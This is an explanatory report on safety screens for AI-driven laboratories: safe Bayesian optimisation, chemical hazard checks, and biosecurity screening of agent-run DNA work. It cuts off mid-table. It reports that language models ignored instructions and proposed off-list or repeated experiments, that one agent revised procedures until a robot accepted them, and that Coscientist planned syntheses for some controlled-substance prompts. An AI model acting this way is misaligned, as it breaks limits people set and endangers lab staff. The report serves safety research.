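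In another replay, the search was for the most potent of 270 possible enzyme inhibitors, some of which chemists could not make. Raising the required probability of successful synthesis from 0.2 to 0.8 cut the share of failed syntheses from 29% to 20%, but roughly doubled the number of molecules tried, from about 22 to 44. Multiplying these averages gives about six failures at 0.2 and nine at 0.8. If each failure were an accident, the stricter threshold would have led to more accidents despite its lower accident rate.

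### SafeOpt and its guarantee

Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015), in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, designed an algorithm called SafeOpt for searches in which every single test must be safe. One of their motivating cases was electrical stimulation of the spinal cord, where a bad setting can hurt the patient. In its simplest form, the rule permits a test of candidate x only if

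μ(x) − βσ(x) ≥ h.

Here μ and σ are the prediction and uncertainty for a safety measure on which higher is safer, h is the safety threshold, and β sets how cautious the rule is. The left-hand side is the lower confidence bound. Unlike expected improvement, which rewards uncertainty about the yield, this rule penalises uncertainty about safety.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the safety measure is the gap between a reaction's peak temperature and the highest temperature the vessel can withstand. The laboratory requires a gap of at least 10 degrees and sets β to 3. The model predicts a gap of 30 degrees for a familiar candidate, with an uncertainty of 5, so the lower bound is 15 and the laboratory may run the test. For a less familiar candidate, it predicts a gap of 40 degrees with an uncertainty of 12. The lower bound is 4, so the laboratory can't run the test, even though the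 predicted gap is larger. If the two candidates are similar, running the first might reduce the uncertainty about the second to 8. Its lower bound would then be 16, and the laboratory could run it.

The permitted set grows outwards in this way from experiments that people know to be safe. The standard version of SafeOpt adds a limit, L, on how fast the safety measure can change between neighbouring candidates. It admits a new candidate at distance d from a permitted one only if the permitted candidate's lower bound, minus L × d, still meets the threshold. SafeOpt then tests the most uncertain permitted candidate that might either be the best or enlarge the set. It cannot jump across an unsafe region, so it will never find the best conditions if they lie on the far side.

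Sui and colleagues tested SafeOpt on data from 351 stimulations of rats with spinal injuries. An ordinary optimiser soon chose settings below the safety threshold, while SafeOpt explored a large part of the safely reachable settings and very rarely chose one below the threshold.

They also proved that, with a probability the user chooses, every test in the campaign stays above the threshold. This is much stronger than requiring a 0.99 probability of safety for each experiment. If each of 100 experiments independently carried a 1% risk, the chance of at least one unsafe result would be 63%.

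The proof needs several things to be true:

- The campaign starts from at least one experiment, and all the starting experiments really are safe.
- The safety measure varies in the way the Gaussian process assumes, and people know an upper bound on its norm, a number that reflects how large and how irregular the function is.
- People know a valid value of L.
- Measurement errors average out to zero and never exceed a known size.
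- The value of β comes from the formula in the proof.

The last condition usually fails in practice. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, found that published implementations set β to 2 or another constant, so the guarantee no longer holds. The constant is convenient because the original proof requires a multiplier so large that hardly any experiment would pass. For a 1% chance of failure, and with the formula's complexity term set to 1, the multiplier is about 170 in the first round.

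Fiedler and colleagues recommend newer formulas that give multipliers only slightly above the usual rules of thumb. But the formulas still need the bound on the norm, and engineers have no reliable way to derive it from what they know about their equipment. In the simulations in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024), a bound that was too low led to unsafe tests. The paper also warns that a very cautious bound can leave the algorithm with no new tests it may run.

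One proposed repair, by Fiedler and colleagues, relies for safety only on L and a limit on the measurement error. Another, in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025), estimates the norm from the data and proves a safety guarantee for the resulting algorithm. The first has the advantage that a chemist can understand L, which is the most the peak temperature could rise for each extra millilitre of reagent. But an estimate of L may be least reliable for runaway reactions, where it matters most. In these reactions, heat speeds up the process that produces it, so a small change in the recipe can cause a huge jump in temperature.

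### Failed experiments and dangerous ones

The word "constraint" can refer to experiments that give no useful result or to ones that could hurt somebody or damage the laboratory. A dangerous experiment can still succeed. For example, a reaction can give an excellent yield while it overheats, and a model trained on failed syntheses would count it as a success. To learn about danger, the software needs a separate measurement, such as temperature or pressure, and a separate threshold.

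Even ordinary failures differ in kind, but software can easily treat them all alike, as happened in a recent campaign on real equipment. Möller and colleagues built Óptima, an agent that sets up and supervises Bayesian optimisation, and connected it to a robot that mixes liquids and measures the contact angle of a droplet on a surface. The goal was an angle of 65°, using ethanol and a detergent. The agent's first program recorded every failure as 180°, the worst possible score.

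One failure was a mixture with 60% ethanol, which the robot could not make from its stock solutions. After that penalty, the next eight suggestions all stayed below 20% ethanol. Two later mixtures, with 30% to 36% ethanol, were good and close to the best results so far, but they counted as failures because a light had shifted slightly and the camera software could no longer find the edge of the droplet. Their 180° scores steered the search away from that promising region as well.

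Óptima identified the scoring error when it reviewed the results. It had already lowered the ethanol limit to 50% with the operator's approval. It now treated missing measurements as missing and retried each one up to two times. The best angle improved from 71.4° to 67.8°, still short of the target. Atlas, the software library that contains Anubis, also gives every failure a bad score by default, according to its guide, *Optimization with a priori unknown constraints*.

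The laboratory has to record why an experiment failed before the software decides what to do next, because retrying is the right response to a shifted light but would be reckless after a pressure alarm. The software should treat an impossible mixture as a known constraint, may retry after a missing measurement, and should stop the campaign after a dangerous event until a person has looked at what happened.

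In a second campaign, Óptima tuned a light-driven reaction in a flow reactor and raised the yield from 30% to 58.8% in 23 experiments. A human-directed campaign on the same platform reached 70.9% but used 50 experiments. Of these, 27 gave no product, compared with two of the agent's experiments. Óptima's monitoring program was set to halt after five consecutive results with no detectable product, because that would suggest a broken instrument. Like A-Lab's stopping rule, this rule does not cover danger.

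Conventional constrained Bayesian optimisation can learn a safety limit by crossing it. *ECCBO* (2024) recounts earlier tests on the Williams-Otto reactor, a standard simulated chemical process, in which this method often chose settings far beyond the safe limits and kept the reactor there until the next update. ECCBO adds a controller that holds the process at its limit, but in one simulation the process still briefly crossed the limit before settling at acceptable conditions. The equipment therefore needs its own limits during the run, because a process can become unsafe on the way to safe settings.

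### When a language model proposes the experiment

Bayesian optimisation can choose only from the search space people give it, whereas a language model can propose any reagent in its training data, and its suggestions can be useful. *Pre-trained knowledge elevates large language models beyond traditional chemical reaction optimizers* (MacKnight, Regio and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods using recorded results from six published sets of reactions. The leading language models matched or beat Bayesian optimisation on the five sets with a single goal, especially where good conditions were rare.

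The team gave the models a list of valid options and used a structured format meant to force a choice from it, but the models still sometimes suggested values not on the list. Some also repeated experiments after being told never to, which the Bayesian software was designed to prevent. An invalid suggestion in this study only wasted one experiment from the budget, but in a laboratory, a separate program has to reject it before the robot receives it.

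Correcting an invalid proposal automatically is riskier than rejecting it. In *ADKO* (2026), software replaces a forbidden option with the permitted one if there is only one, and otherwise drops the candidate. The replacement keeps each agent to its assigned solvent, but the laboratory then runs an experiment that the model did not propose. A temperature that was reasonable for the original solvent may be too high for its replacement.

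The chemist's constraint function may have no entry for a reagent that is new to the campaign. The Gaussian process has no measurements of the reagent and cannot calculate how similar it is to anything the laboratory has tested unless somebody supplies numerical descriptions of the molecules. Without that similarity, SafeOpt cannot produce a meaningful lower bound. The sensible default is to treat any unlisted reagent as infeasible until someone has assessed it and added it to the list.

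Language models may also pay too little attention to experimental results. *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains* (2025) found that agents performed about equally well whether they received the real outcomes or the same outcomes randomly shuffled. Their choices apparently came more from prior knowledge than from the data. If that carries over to safety, an agent could keep proposing hotter experiments even as the measured temperatures climbed. Newer models may do better, but the one that Yeow, Xiao and colleagues (July 2026) tested in *Large language models do not replace chemists in a closed-loop catalysis experiment* still concentrated on a narrow group of recipes and made reasoning errors that only human inspection caught, according to Möller and colleagues' summary.

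Proposing one experiment at a time may help. Cissé, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Can we automate scientific reasoning in closed-loop experiments using large language models?*, found that language models working without Bayesian optimisation did best this way. Each result can also be used in the safety check on the next experiment, which isn't possible when 384 wells are run as one batch.

An agent like Óptima can also change the search, because it writes the campaign program, including the ranges. In one computational project, Óptima expanded the list of candidates from 360 to 2,592. The agent can change any limit that exists only in that program. In the flow-chemistry campaign, a separate service on the robot's computer checked the requested conditions against what the equipment could currently do, so an error in the agent's program would not by itself have widened the permitted range.

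## Screening proposed chemistry for hazards

Somebody has to assess a new reagent before it goes on the permitted list. A hazard screen, which checks a proposed experiment for danger before it runs, can do part of that work. In chemistry, the screen has to examine the substances, how they affect one another, the quantities and the equipment.

Suppose an agent proposes to add an oxidising liquid to an organic compound in a flammable solvent, then stir the mixture in a closed vessel. The compound is new, so no supplier sells it. Chemists run oxidations routinely, so a screen that rejected all of them would be useless.

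### Identifying the substances

The software must first identify the substances in the protocol. Chemists may refer to a compound by a common name, a systematic name, a Chemical Abstracts Service (CAS) registry number or a SMILES string, a line of text that encodes the structure. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Molecular LLM Agents*, note that different valid strings can describe the same molecule. The software therefore has to convert every entry to one standard form before looking it up. Li and colleagues also warn that errors in an agent's text can carry over into a physical experiment. An agent that drops a charge or confuses two units may look up the wrong hazard.

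The list should include solvents, catalysts, the expected product, cleaning liquids and anything the robot adds to stop the reaction. It should also include concentrations, because dilute and concentrated solutions of the same acid can share a registry number but have very different hazards.

### Hazard classes and legal controls

Most hazard data come from safety data sheets, which suppliers provide with hazardous chemicals. A sheet has 16 numbered sections. Section 2 gives the hazard classification, section 7 covers handling and storage, section 10 lists incompatible materials and section 13 deals with disposal.

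The classification follows the Globally Harmonized System of Classification and Labelling of Chemicals (GHS), a United Nations scheme. UNED's *Pautas manejo agentes quimicos*, a Spanish university guide to handling chemicals, groups the hazards as physical, health and environmental. Physical hazards include explosives, flammable liquids and oxidisers. Health hazards include acute toxicity and skin corrosion, and the main environmental hazard is toxicity to aquatic life. Most classes have numbered categories, with category 1 the most severe.

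A safety data sheet describes a product as the supplier sells it. Agilent's sheet for a bottle of calibration solution lists no special measures against fire or explosion. That is useful for storing the bottle, but it does not cover everything an agent might mix with the solution. Classifications can also differ between suppliers and countries. ACS Publications' *Cómo incorporar información sobre seguridad química en tu trabajo* (2026), a notice for a chemists' discussion, lists the limits of safety data sheets and inconsistent national rules as obstacles to describing chemical risks accurately.

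The screen also checks legal controls. The Chemical Weapons Convention has three schedules of toxic chemicals and the precursors used to make them. The Australia Group, an association of governments, keeps a further list of precursors for export control, and national drug laws add their own lists. Some laboratories hold licences for listed substances, so the software needs a record of its laboratory's licences, which the safety office should maintain.

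In the hypothetical proposal, the software finds an oxidising liquid and a flammable liquid, neither legally controlled, and has no data on the new compound.

### Checking combinations

A screen that considered a liquid oxidiser and a flammable solvent separately could pass both, because the laboratory already stores them and neither is an explosive. But together they can start a fire or make one much worse. Section 10 of the oxidiser's safety data sheet commonly lists flammable or combustible materials as incompatible, and the same section of the solvent's sheet commonly lists strong oxidisers.

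Software can use a compatibility table to find pairs of chemicals that are dangerous to mix. The rows and columns are groups of chemicals, and each cell gives the expected effect of mixing two of them, such as heat, fire or toxic gas. The software assigns every substance to its groups and looks up each pair. A mixture of ten ingredients has 45 pairs, which a program can easily check, but it also has 120 combinations of three, which tables rarely cover.

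*Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (2026) describes how VERID, a system for automated laboratories, turns compatibility tables into rules software can check. VERID applies these rules in a digital twin, a software model of the laboratory for rehearsing protocols, and rejects reagent combinations that could react dangerously.

Automatic rejection makes less sense when the table's groups are broad. In the Toronto campaign by Liu and colleagues, the agent proposed testing six oxidant systems on a compound dissolved in a flammable solvent. Experimental chemists reviewed the design, and people prepared the plate. Each well held 0.2 millilitres in total, and the 28 wells together contained less than 3 millilitres of the solvent stock. A rule against every mixture of an oxidiser and a flammable liquid would have blocked the whole campaign. A match in the table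 should therefore prompt a check of concentration and quantity, unless the pair is dangerous even in tiny amounts.

### Heat, gas, scale and equipment

Chemists can estimate how far a reaction would warm its mixture if no heat escaped:

ΔT = qc/s

Here q is the heat released per mole of reactant, c is the concentration of that reactant, and s is the heat needed to warm one litre of the mixture by one degree. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reaction releases 100 kilojoules per mole, the concentration is 1 mole per litre and s is 2 kilojoules. The temperature could rise by 50 degrees, taking a mixture that started at 25 °C to 75 °C, well above the 66 °C boiling point of tetrahydrofuran. Halving the concentration would halve the rise and keep the mixture at or below 50 °C.

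The formula leaves out the faster heat loss from small vessels, so a safe result in a well is weak evidence that the reaction will be safe in a flask. It also leaves out how quickly the heat is released. The same total heat may be manageable over six hours and dangerous in six seconds.

Gas produced by a reaction can burst a closed vessel. A hundredth of a mole of gas occupies about 240 millilitres at room temperature and atmospheric pressure, so it would add roughly 2.4 atmospheres of pressure to a vessel with 100 millilitres of free space. Shrinking the reaction and the vessel in proportion leaves that pressure unchanged, although a smaller vessel does less damage if it bursts.

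The screen then checks these estimates against the vessel's pressure rating, the cooling capacity and the materials of the seals and tubing. The 1974 explosion at a chemical plant in Flixborough, England, killed 28 people after piping failed and released about 30 tons of cyclohexane vapour. According to IUPAC, the international chemistry union, the site had no engineer qualified to review the mechanical design. Looking up cyclohexane's hazards would have confirmed that it was flammable, but would not have shown that the piping would fail.

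### Allow, change, escalate or refuse

After these checks, the software can allow the experiment, ask for a change, escalate or refuse. It can allow a reaction when it has data on every substance and the estimated heat and pressure stay within the operating limits, the stated range in which the system may act. It can ask for a change when a specific one, such as a lower concentration or a vented vessel, would remove the problem. The altered protocol has to go through the whole screen again, because a change can introduce a new hazard. Adding solvent, for example, usually reduces the temperature rise but also puts more flammable liquid in the vessel.

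When hazard data are missing, the software should escalate the decision to a chemist. For the invented oxidation, it might require a vented vessel and a lower concentration, but it would still have no data on the new compound. A chemist could then approve a test on a few milligrams with a temperature sensor, or decide that even this needs more analysis. The software should refuse when no change would make the experiment acceptable, such as when someone without authority asks for a chemical weapon.

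### What published agents check

*Augmenting large language models with chemistry tools* (Bran, Cox and colleagues, 2024) describes ChemCrow, a chemistry agent built on GPT-4 that performs part of this screen. ChemCrow has 18 tools, three of them for safety. One of these takes a molecule's registry number or SMILES string and compares it with the Chemical Weapons Convention schedules and the Australia Group's precursor list. ChemCrow runs this check automatically when a user asks it to make a molecule or explain how to make one, and it stops work if it finds a match. If there is no match, the tool calculates the molecule's structural similarity to each listed substance on a scale from 0 to 1 and gives a warning if any score exceeds 0.35.

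The second tool checks whether PubChem, a public chemical database, rates the molecule "Explosive" under GHS. It also runs automatically on synthesis requests and returns a warning or an error. The third summarises risks to the operator and the environment, GHS information and any legal controls. Where PubChem has no information, GPT-4 may fill the gap but must state that it has done so. ChemCrow also asks the user's permission before starting a synthesis on the robot.

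All three tools take one molecule at a time, so none of them would detect an incompatible pair or an excessive volume. When the robot platform reports a fault in a procedure, ChemCrow revises the procedure, for instance by adding solvent, until the platform accepts it. These revisions make the procedure executable but not necessarily safe.

Bran and colleagues illustrated the safety tools with examples. In one, ChemCrow gave general precautions for making a common painkiller, and in another it stopped because the molecule was on a control list. They did not run a scored safety test, so their paper gives no rate of missed hazards or false alarms.

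In *Emergent autonomous scientific research capabilities of large language models*, the first version of the Coscientist paper, Boiko, MacKnight and Gomes (2023) ran a small test of dangerous requests. They took substances from two US schedules of controlled drugs and a list of known chemical weapons, gave them to the agent as names, registry numbers or SMILES strings, and recorded whether it would plan a synthesis. The system had no separate hazard screen, so any refusal had to come from the language model. The researchers did not carry out any of these syntheses.

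The agent produced a plan for four of the 11 prompts and refused seven. It refused two immediately because it recognised a name, and the other five only after searching the web. Eleven prompts are too few for a precise failure rate, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 11% to 69%. The test included no harmless requests, so it could not measure how often the agent refused legitimate work. The model dates from early 2023, so the result is a poor guide to current models.

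Most of those refusals depended on information the agent happened to find online. Boiko and colleagues report in the later *Nature* paper that Coscientist retrieved Wikipedia pages in about half of cases in its chemistry experiments. A laboratory can reduce this dependence by giving the agent a maintained hazard database and requiring it to check the database. Boiko and colleagues also thought the agent was less likely to recognise possible misuse of unknown compounds. They moved the dual-use study to the supplement of the *Nature* paper and withheld the full code, data and prompts until the United States had regulations for AI in science.

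*Controlling Risks of AI in Chemical Science with Agents* (He, Guan and colleagues, 2023) describes SciGuard, a separate agent that sits between the user and other chemistry software. Its inputs are the user's request, written safety principles, hazard databases, legal documents and records of earlier interactions. A language model reads the request and selects databases to search or tools to run, such as a toxicity predictor. It adds the results to its context and repeats the process until it can answer, request confirmation or refuse. It decides by reasoning over this material, without a fixed numerical threshold.

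He et al. tested SciGuard on 432 harmful requests, covering hazards from explosives to pathogens. Another language model scored the answers for harmlessness, with 5 as the best score.

| System | Harmlessness, out of 5 | Correct answers on chemical hazards and handling | Correct answers on law |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 4.89 | 87.5% | 68.6% |
| ChemCrow with GPT-4 | 4.92 | 80.0% | 70.0% |
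| SciGuard with GPT-4 | 5.00 | 90.0% | 84.3% |

The systems differ little in harmlessness because GPT-4 alone already scored close to the maximum. They differ more on the legal questions, where SciGuard could search a collection of laws. It still got 11 of the 70 wrong, which is too many for a laboratory to rely on it for licensing decisions.

A program that refused every request would also score well on harmlessness. He and colleagues therefore added 115 ordinary questions about chemistry and biology, and report that SciGuard could still give helpful answers. Legitimate work with toxic substances would be a harder test of excessive caution than common questions are. The paper gives insecticide research as an example of such work where context matters. He and colleagues acknowledge that SciGuard may still restrict safe substances or overlook hazardous ones, and that its judgement depends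 partly on what the user tells it. Nanowerk's *Agent safeguard shows AI can tackle chemistry without courting disaster* (2025) reports that the work was published in the journal *AI for Science*.

El Agente Seguro, which Kang, Leong and colleagues posted on ChemRxiv in June 2026, is an agent for chemical safety. Liu and colleagues, whose team overlaps with theirs, suggest using it to assess hazards before a person approves a campaign's limits. The assessment would have to cover the whole range those limits permit. The Toronto system's checks, which Liu and colleagues call "operational rather than chemical", ensured that the agent used an approved measurement method and stayed within its budget, but did not assess whether an experiment was hazardous.

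The published tests of Coscientist and SciGuard mostly measure whether a system detects harmful requests. They provide little evidence about whether it would detect that an honest chemist's reaction is too concentrated or needs a vented vessel.

### Lists, calculations and judgement

A screen can combine several methods, each of which fails in different circumstances.

| Method | Most useful for | Main weakness |
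|---|---|---|
| Lists of hazardous or controlled substances | Fast, repeatable checks of known substances | No entry for a new compound |
| Compatibility tables | Known dangerous pairs | Little account of quantity or dilution |
| Calculated reaction energetics | Heat from a specified reaction, even with a new compound | Unexpected side reactions and uncertain rates |
| Learned predictors | New molecules similar to measured ones | Unreliable for unfamiliar structures |
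| Language-model judgement | Reading a whole protocol in context | Fluent mistakes and inconsistent answers |

Some current agents already combine them. Edison Scientific's *Molecules*, for example, can check GHS classifications and calculate reaction thermodynamics.

Learned predictors estimate a molecule's hazards from its structure, using measurements of other molecules. The free QSAR Toolbox supports a related method called read-across, in which a chemist estimates a missing value from experimental data on similar compounds. Both methods can fail when a small structural change has a large effect. Toxicity predictors are also dual use, because someone could use their rankings to find toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. *Censoring chemical data to mitigate dual use risk* raises this concern about predictive chemistry models generally, so a laboratory has reason to restrict access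 to both the predictor and the robot.

Language models can combine information that the other methods leave separate. *MolSafeEval* (2026), a test of molecules designed by AI, gives a language model a structured collection of toxicology data and hazard rules to reason from, instead of a narrow toxicity predictor. In process engineering, *Design of an Artificial Intelligence Agent for Inherent Safety Assessment* (Alviz-Meza and González-Delgado, 2026) uses language models to calculate a safety index from factors such as heat of reaction, toxicity and flammability.

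Language models may be unreliable judges of chemistry. When Bran and colleagues compared ChemCrow with GPT-4 on 14 chemistry tasks, four expert chemists preferred ChemCrow's answers, mainly because the chemistry was more accurate, but a language model preferred GPT-4's, which were more fluent and looked more complete. A study by He and colleagues also used a language model as a judge, but checked a sample of its scores against people's and found strong agreement. The results differ because the judge in that study had to recognise refusals, which is easier than recognising errors in chemistry.

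It is safest to let a language model flag hazards but not dismiss them. If a table lists two chemicals as incompatible, the model can explain why the quantities make the combination acceptable, but a person or a validated calculation decides whether to allow it. The model can also flag a protocol that has passed every other check.

### What a screen can miss

New compounds are the hardest to screen because making them is often the purpose of the laboratory. Stuart (2023) observes in *Mining the Chemical Literature to Support Lab Risk Assessments* that laboratory work is often novel and that the literature that chemists use to develop procedures describes the risks poorly.

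A missing database entry can be mistaken for evidence of safety. If PubChem has no "Explosive" rating for a molecule, the molecule may have been tested and found stable, or it may never have been tested. Software should record these cases differently and treat the hazard of an untested molecule as unknown. ChemCrow requires GPT-4 to disclose its guesses, which helps as long as no later step treats a guess as a measurement.

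The Chemical Safety Library is meant to fill some gaps in the data on hazardous combinations of reagents. Durbin, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Chemical Safety Library*, describe it as an open collection of hazardous reactions to which chemists can submit incident reports. They also searched PubChem for further dangerous reactions between two or more reagents. Such a library can include near misses that no supplier would put on a data sheet, but only if somebody reports them.

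By-products are easy to miss because a protocol usually names only the ingredients and the intended product. *Risks of AI scientists* warns that an agent could follow every step correctly and still generate a toxic gas. The screen therefore needs a prediction of what else may form, including during heating and clean-up. When the prediction is uncertain, ventilation and a gas sensor offer protection even if the by-product is misidentified.

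Waste containers can combine chemicals from experiments that were safe separately. Suppose a robot empties an oxidising mixture into a waste bottle in the morning and a flammable solvent into the same bottle in the afternoon. Both protocols might pass the screen, because neither includes the dangerous mixture. The software therefore has to track the contents of each waste container and check every addition as if it were another reaction. Spill absorbents also have to be compatible with the chemicals they absorb. Agilent's data sheet includes sawdust among its suggested absorbents, which may suit that product, but sawdust is combustible and a poor choice for a strong oxidiser.

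The same problem can arise within one protocol. An early step may leave oxidiser in a tube, and a later step may rinse the tube with flammable solvent. *Safe(r) self-driving labs*, a forum post, describes how the model, the planner and the robot can each work correctly while the whole system fails because they do not share the same information about the laboratory. To catch the leftover oxidiser, the screen would need to track each vessel's contents from step to step.

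### Wrongly blocked work and missed hazards

A stricter screen misses fewer hazards but blocks more harmless work. Suppose a review costs $50 of a chemist's time and a serious accident costs $500,000, though a price can't fully represent an injury. If the chemist would reliably catch the problem, the review is worthwhile whenever the chance of an accident exceeds one in 10,000. This is why a screen should send an experiment for review even when it is probably safe.

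If a screen had wrongly flagged 1% of the 29,527 mixtures in Ginkgo's campaign, staff would have had about 295 extra reviews. At ten minutes each, these would have taken 49 hours, which staff could manage over a six-month project. If the screen had wrongly flagged 5%, the reviews would have taken almost 250 hours, and people might have begun approving requests without reading them properly. Reviewing whole ranges of mixtures at once would reduce the work.

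Wrongly blocking an experiment usually causes a delay, and someone can reverse the decision, but missing a hazard may cause irreversible harm. *LabSafety Bench* (2024) cites US figures for accidental chemical releases between April 2020 and July 2024, which include 57 deaths, 227 serious injuries and 197 cases of substantial property damage. Those figures are not limited to laboratories, so they show how severe releases can be but don't indicate how often an automated laboratory would have one.

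A laboratory can measure how often its screen raises false alarms by running it on past experiments that chemists reviewed and completed safely. Missed hazards are harder to measure because most laboratories have had few serious accidents. A laboratory can test the screen on records of incidents at other laboratories, but those records should include the original quantities, equipment and order of steps, because the names of the chemicals alone leave out much of what made the incidents dangerous.

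## Screening proposed biology for misuse and containment

Chemistry screens mostly look for experiments that could go wrong. In biology, an experiment that goes to plan can also produce something that infects people, animals or crops. That possibility drew attention in November 2026, when *Nature* published a study of AutoDNA, an automated laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University where agents plan and run molecular biology experiments on request.

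### What AutoDNA ran and what it checked

*An AI-native experimental laboratory for autonomous biomolecular engineering* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025, preprint) describes a laboratory where users type requests in everyday language. A planning agent drafts candidate procedures with help from a literature agent, and a reagent agent discards any that need something the laboratory doesn't have. A programming agent turns the rest into code for the instruments, and a hardware agent schedules the work, runs it and returns the results. The planning agent then decides whether to stop or try an improved version. The underlying model is Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to VnExpress' *Tác nhân AI tự vận hành phòng thí nghiệm sinh học* (2026).

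The Chinese news site 新浪网, in *刚刚，上海交大AI原生实验室AutoDNA登上Nature* (2026), summarises the experiments in the published version. AutoDNA used a commercial kit to test for African swine fever virus and identified a cancer-related mutation in a patient's sample. It also tuned a method of building DNA with enzymes until each added nucleotide attached 97.8% of the time on average, about as well as human experts had managed. The longest job, which took 203.5 hours and 11,382 hardware steps, stored a short text in 78 strands of DNA and read it back correctly.

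AutoDNA's agents tuned the DNA synthesis without a preset list of settings to search. They chose to change the washing buffer, add a surfactant and raise several concentrations. Ginkgo, by contrast, had limited GPT-5 to listed reagents and permitted volumes. AutoDNA's reagent agent limited procedures to what was in stock, so whoever stocked the lab strongly influenced what the agents could make.

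Turner (2026) notes in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* that people still built and configured the laboratory, prepared reagents, dealt with a few equipment failures and interpreted some of the results. During the storage job, staff replaced buffers and tubes, cleared waste and added 108 pipette tips, all of which a technician can do without knowing what DNA the laboratory is making.

Before the instruments start, AutoDNA runs the generated code in a simple digital twin, a simulation that tracks liquid volumes and checks instrument settings and the positions of tubes and plates. In one experiment, the simulation exposed code that would have measured fluorescence before the sample was in the instrument. Finding such an error in simulation avoids wasting a run.

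### Operational safety and biosecurity

James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford University, praised the simulation in a commentary that *Nature* published with the study. But he warned, in a passage Turner quotes, that "operational safety is not the same as biosecurity". Biosecurity here means protection against deliberate misuse of biology. Zou wants laboratories to screen experiments before running them, particularly as more people gain access.

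Screening proposed DNA synthesis for misuse requires knowing what the DNA encodes and what the user wants it for. A simulation can't do this screening, because the volumes, positions and settings it checks could be identical for a strand that stores a sentence and a strand that forms part of a toxin gene.

Julius Lucks, a synthetic biologist, raised a different worry in *Nature*'s news coverage, which Turner also quotes. Once somebody has set up the operation, Lucks said, "you're not in the loop" and can't keep track of it. Haibo Chen, who co-authored the study, replied that the laboratory would need a dedicated biosafety and biosecurity plan, including explicit human authorisation and a way to monitor and pause running experiments.

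Chen concedes much of the point in his reply but doesn't specify what the person would authorise. The storage job averaged one hardware step every 64 seconds for more than eight days. Nobody could usefully approve each step, and most steps, such as moving a tube, don't reveal the job's purpose. A reviewer would learn far more from the original request, the list of sequences and the complete procedure, all of which exist before the robots move. The same reviewer would need to look again if the agents changed the procedure in a later round.

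The published demonstrations were far from dangerous biology. They involved only nucleic acids (DNA and RNA), not living cells or animals, and Turner points out that they don't establish whether a novice could do harmful work with the system. In the preprint's version of the storage job, each strand was eight letters long, too short to encode even three of the amino acids that make up proteins. Longer strands would have been difficult to make, because at a 97.8% success rate per letter, about 84% of eight-letter strands would come out complete but only about 11% of hundred-letter strands would. The case for a biosecurity screen therefore rests on what later laboratories may be able to do, and on a screen being easier to build in before outside users arrive.

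### Judging a biological proposal

AutoDNA's swine fever test illustrates what a screen would have to determine. Suppose a user asks an automated laboratory to run a similar test on a batch of samples.

The screen could start with the person making the request. A veterinary laboratory has an obvious reason to test for swine fever and can confirm who its staff are. An unknown user with no stated affiliation might also have a good reason, but the autonomous laboratory would have to ask for it. When an AI agent submits the request, the laboratory needs the name of the person it is acting for, because only a person can explain the request's purpose or take responsibility for it.

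The screen would then check organisms and sequences. A search for the name of African swine fever virus would flag the proposal, because the virus can kill nearly every pig in a herd and the United States restricts who may possess it. This would probably be a false alarm, since the proposed test only detects a stretch of the virus's DNA, and laboratories need to run it often to help stop an outbreak.

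The whole protocol indicates an experiment's purpose better than any single step does. Mixing a sample with a test kit, keeping it warm and measuring fluorescence is a way to detect a virus, but the same steps could also begin an experiment that grows virus from the positive samples. A program that read one step at a time could not distinguish the two experiments.

The containment an experiment needs depends on what is in the samples, which the protocol may not state. The robot's code could be identical for blood from a sick pig and for purified DNA. The blood may contain live virus, which would need a secure room, whereas the purified DNA contains none and might not need one. Risk groups don't settle this either, because they reflect harm to people and the virus in this example doesn't infect people. The software therefore needs a record of how the samples were prepared, what each room is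 equipped to contain, and which work the committee has approved there.

A good answer to one screening question can't make up for a bad answer to another. For example, a respected veterinary institute may send live virus to an open bench, or a project that nobody should run may take place in a high-containment room. It therefore makes sense for the laboratory to act on the most serious unresolved concern instead of averaging the answers into one score.

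### Screening DNA orders and customers

The most established form of biological screening happens when somebody buys synthetic DNA. Companies that screen compare the ordered sequence with sequences from known pathogens and toxins. When the software finds a close match, a specialist has to decide whether the matching part contributes to harm, because dangerous microbes share many ordinary genes with harmless relatives. The company also checks that the customer and their institution are real and that the order makes sense for their work.

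Customer checks seem to be the less developed half of DNA synthesis screening. *AI-Assisted Customer Screening for DNA Synthesis Orders* (2026) criticises a recent proposal for enforceable standards because it covers customer checks in too little detail. It also points to work by Tessa Alexanian and Sarah Carter on turning official guidance into practical tools.

In the United States, nucleic acid screening began as a voluntary practice. Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026), in *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*, trace it to the chemical synthesis of poliovirus in 2002, which showed that gene synthesis was dual use. Private groups developed screening software in the mid-2000s. The government issued voluntary guidance in 2010 and revised it in 2023, and an executive order made screening a condition of federal funding. Another executive order revoked that condition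 in mid-2025, and Epstein and colleagues describe the path since then as uncertain.

By contrast, ARI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026), a report by an American advocacy group, credits both the Biden and Trump administrations with requiring federally funded researchers to buy from companies that screen. Epstein and colleagues' account is more recent and follows the orders one by one, so a laboratory shouldn't assume that the funding condition is in force. ARI agrees that the country had no universal screening requirement as of February.

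The British government's screening guidance of October 2024 is not legally binding. The European Commission proposed compulsory screening in December 2025 as part of a planned Biotech Act. In March 2026, RAND Europe's *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union* still described screening across the European Economic Area as largely voluntary.

The strongest legal duties apply to the dangerous material itself. The US Federal Select Agent Program controls possession of listed pathogens and toxins. Britain's Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001 requires premises to notify the government if they hold listed pathogens or toxins, and the EU controls the export of listed ones. A laboratory can therefore break the law by making or holding a listed pathogen, even where no law requires anyone to screen DNA orders.

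The share of synthetic DNA orders that are screened is uncertain. ARI cites an expert estimate that 20% go unscreened. Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026), in *Compounding Asymmetries in Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, report that only a small fraction of more than 700 known providers worldwide have publicly identifiable screening. Both figures could be right if a few large companies that screen receive most of the orders. Some small companies may also screen without advertising it. Zakaria and colleagues add that providers in poorer countries are often not required to screen because their governments haven't yet considered the issue, not because anyone opposes it.

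RAND Europe, part of the research organisation RAND, estimated what wider screening would be worth to Europe over ten years.

| Policy | Estimated benefit per year |
|---|---|
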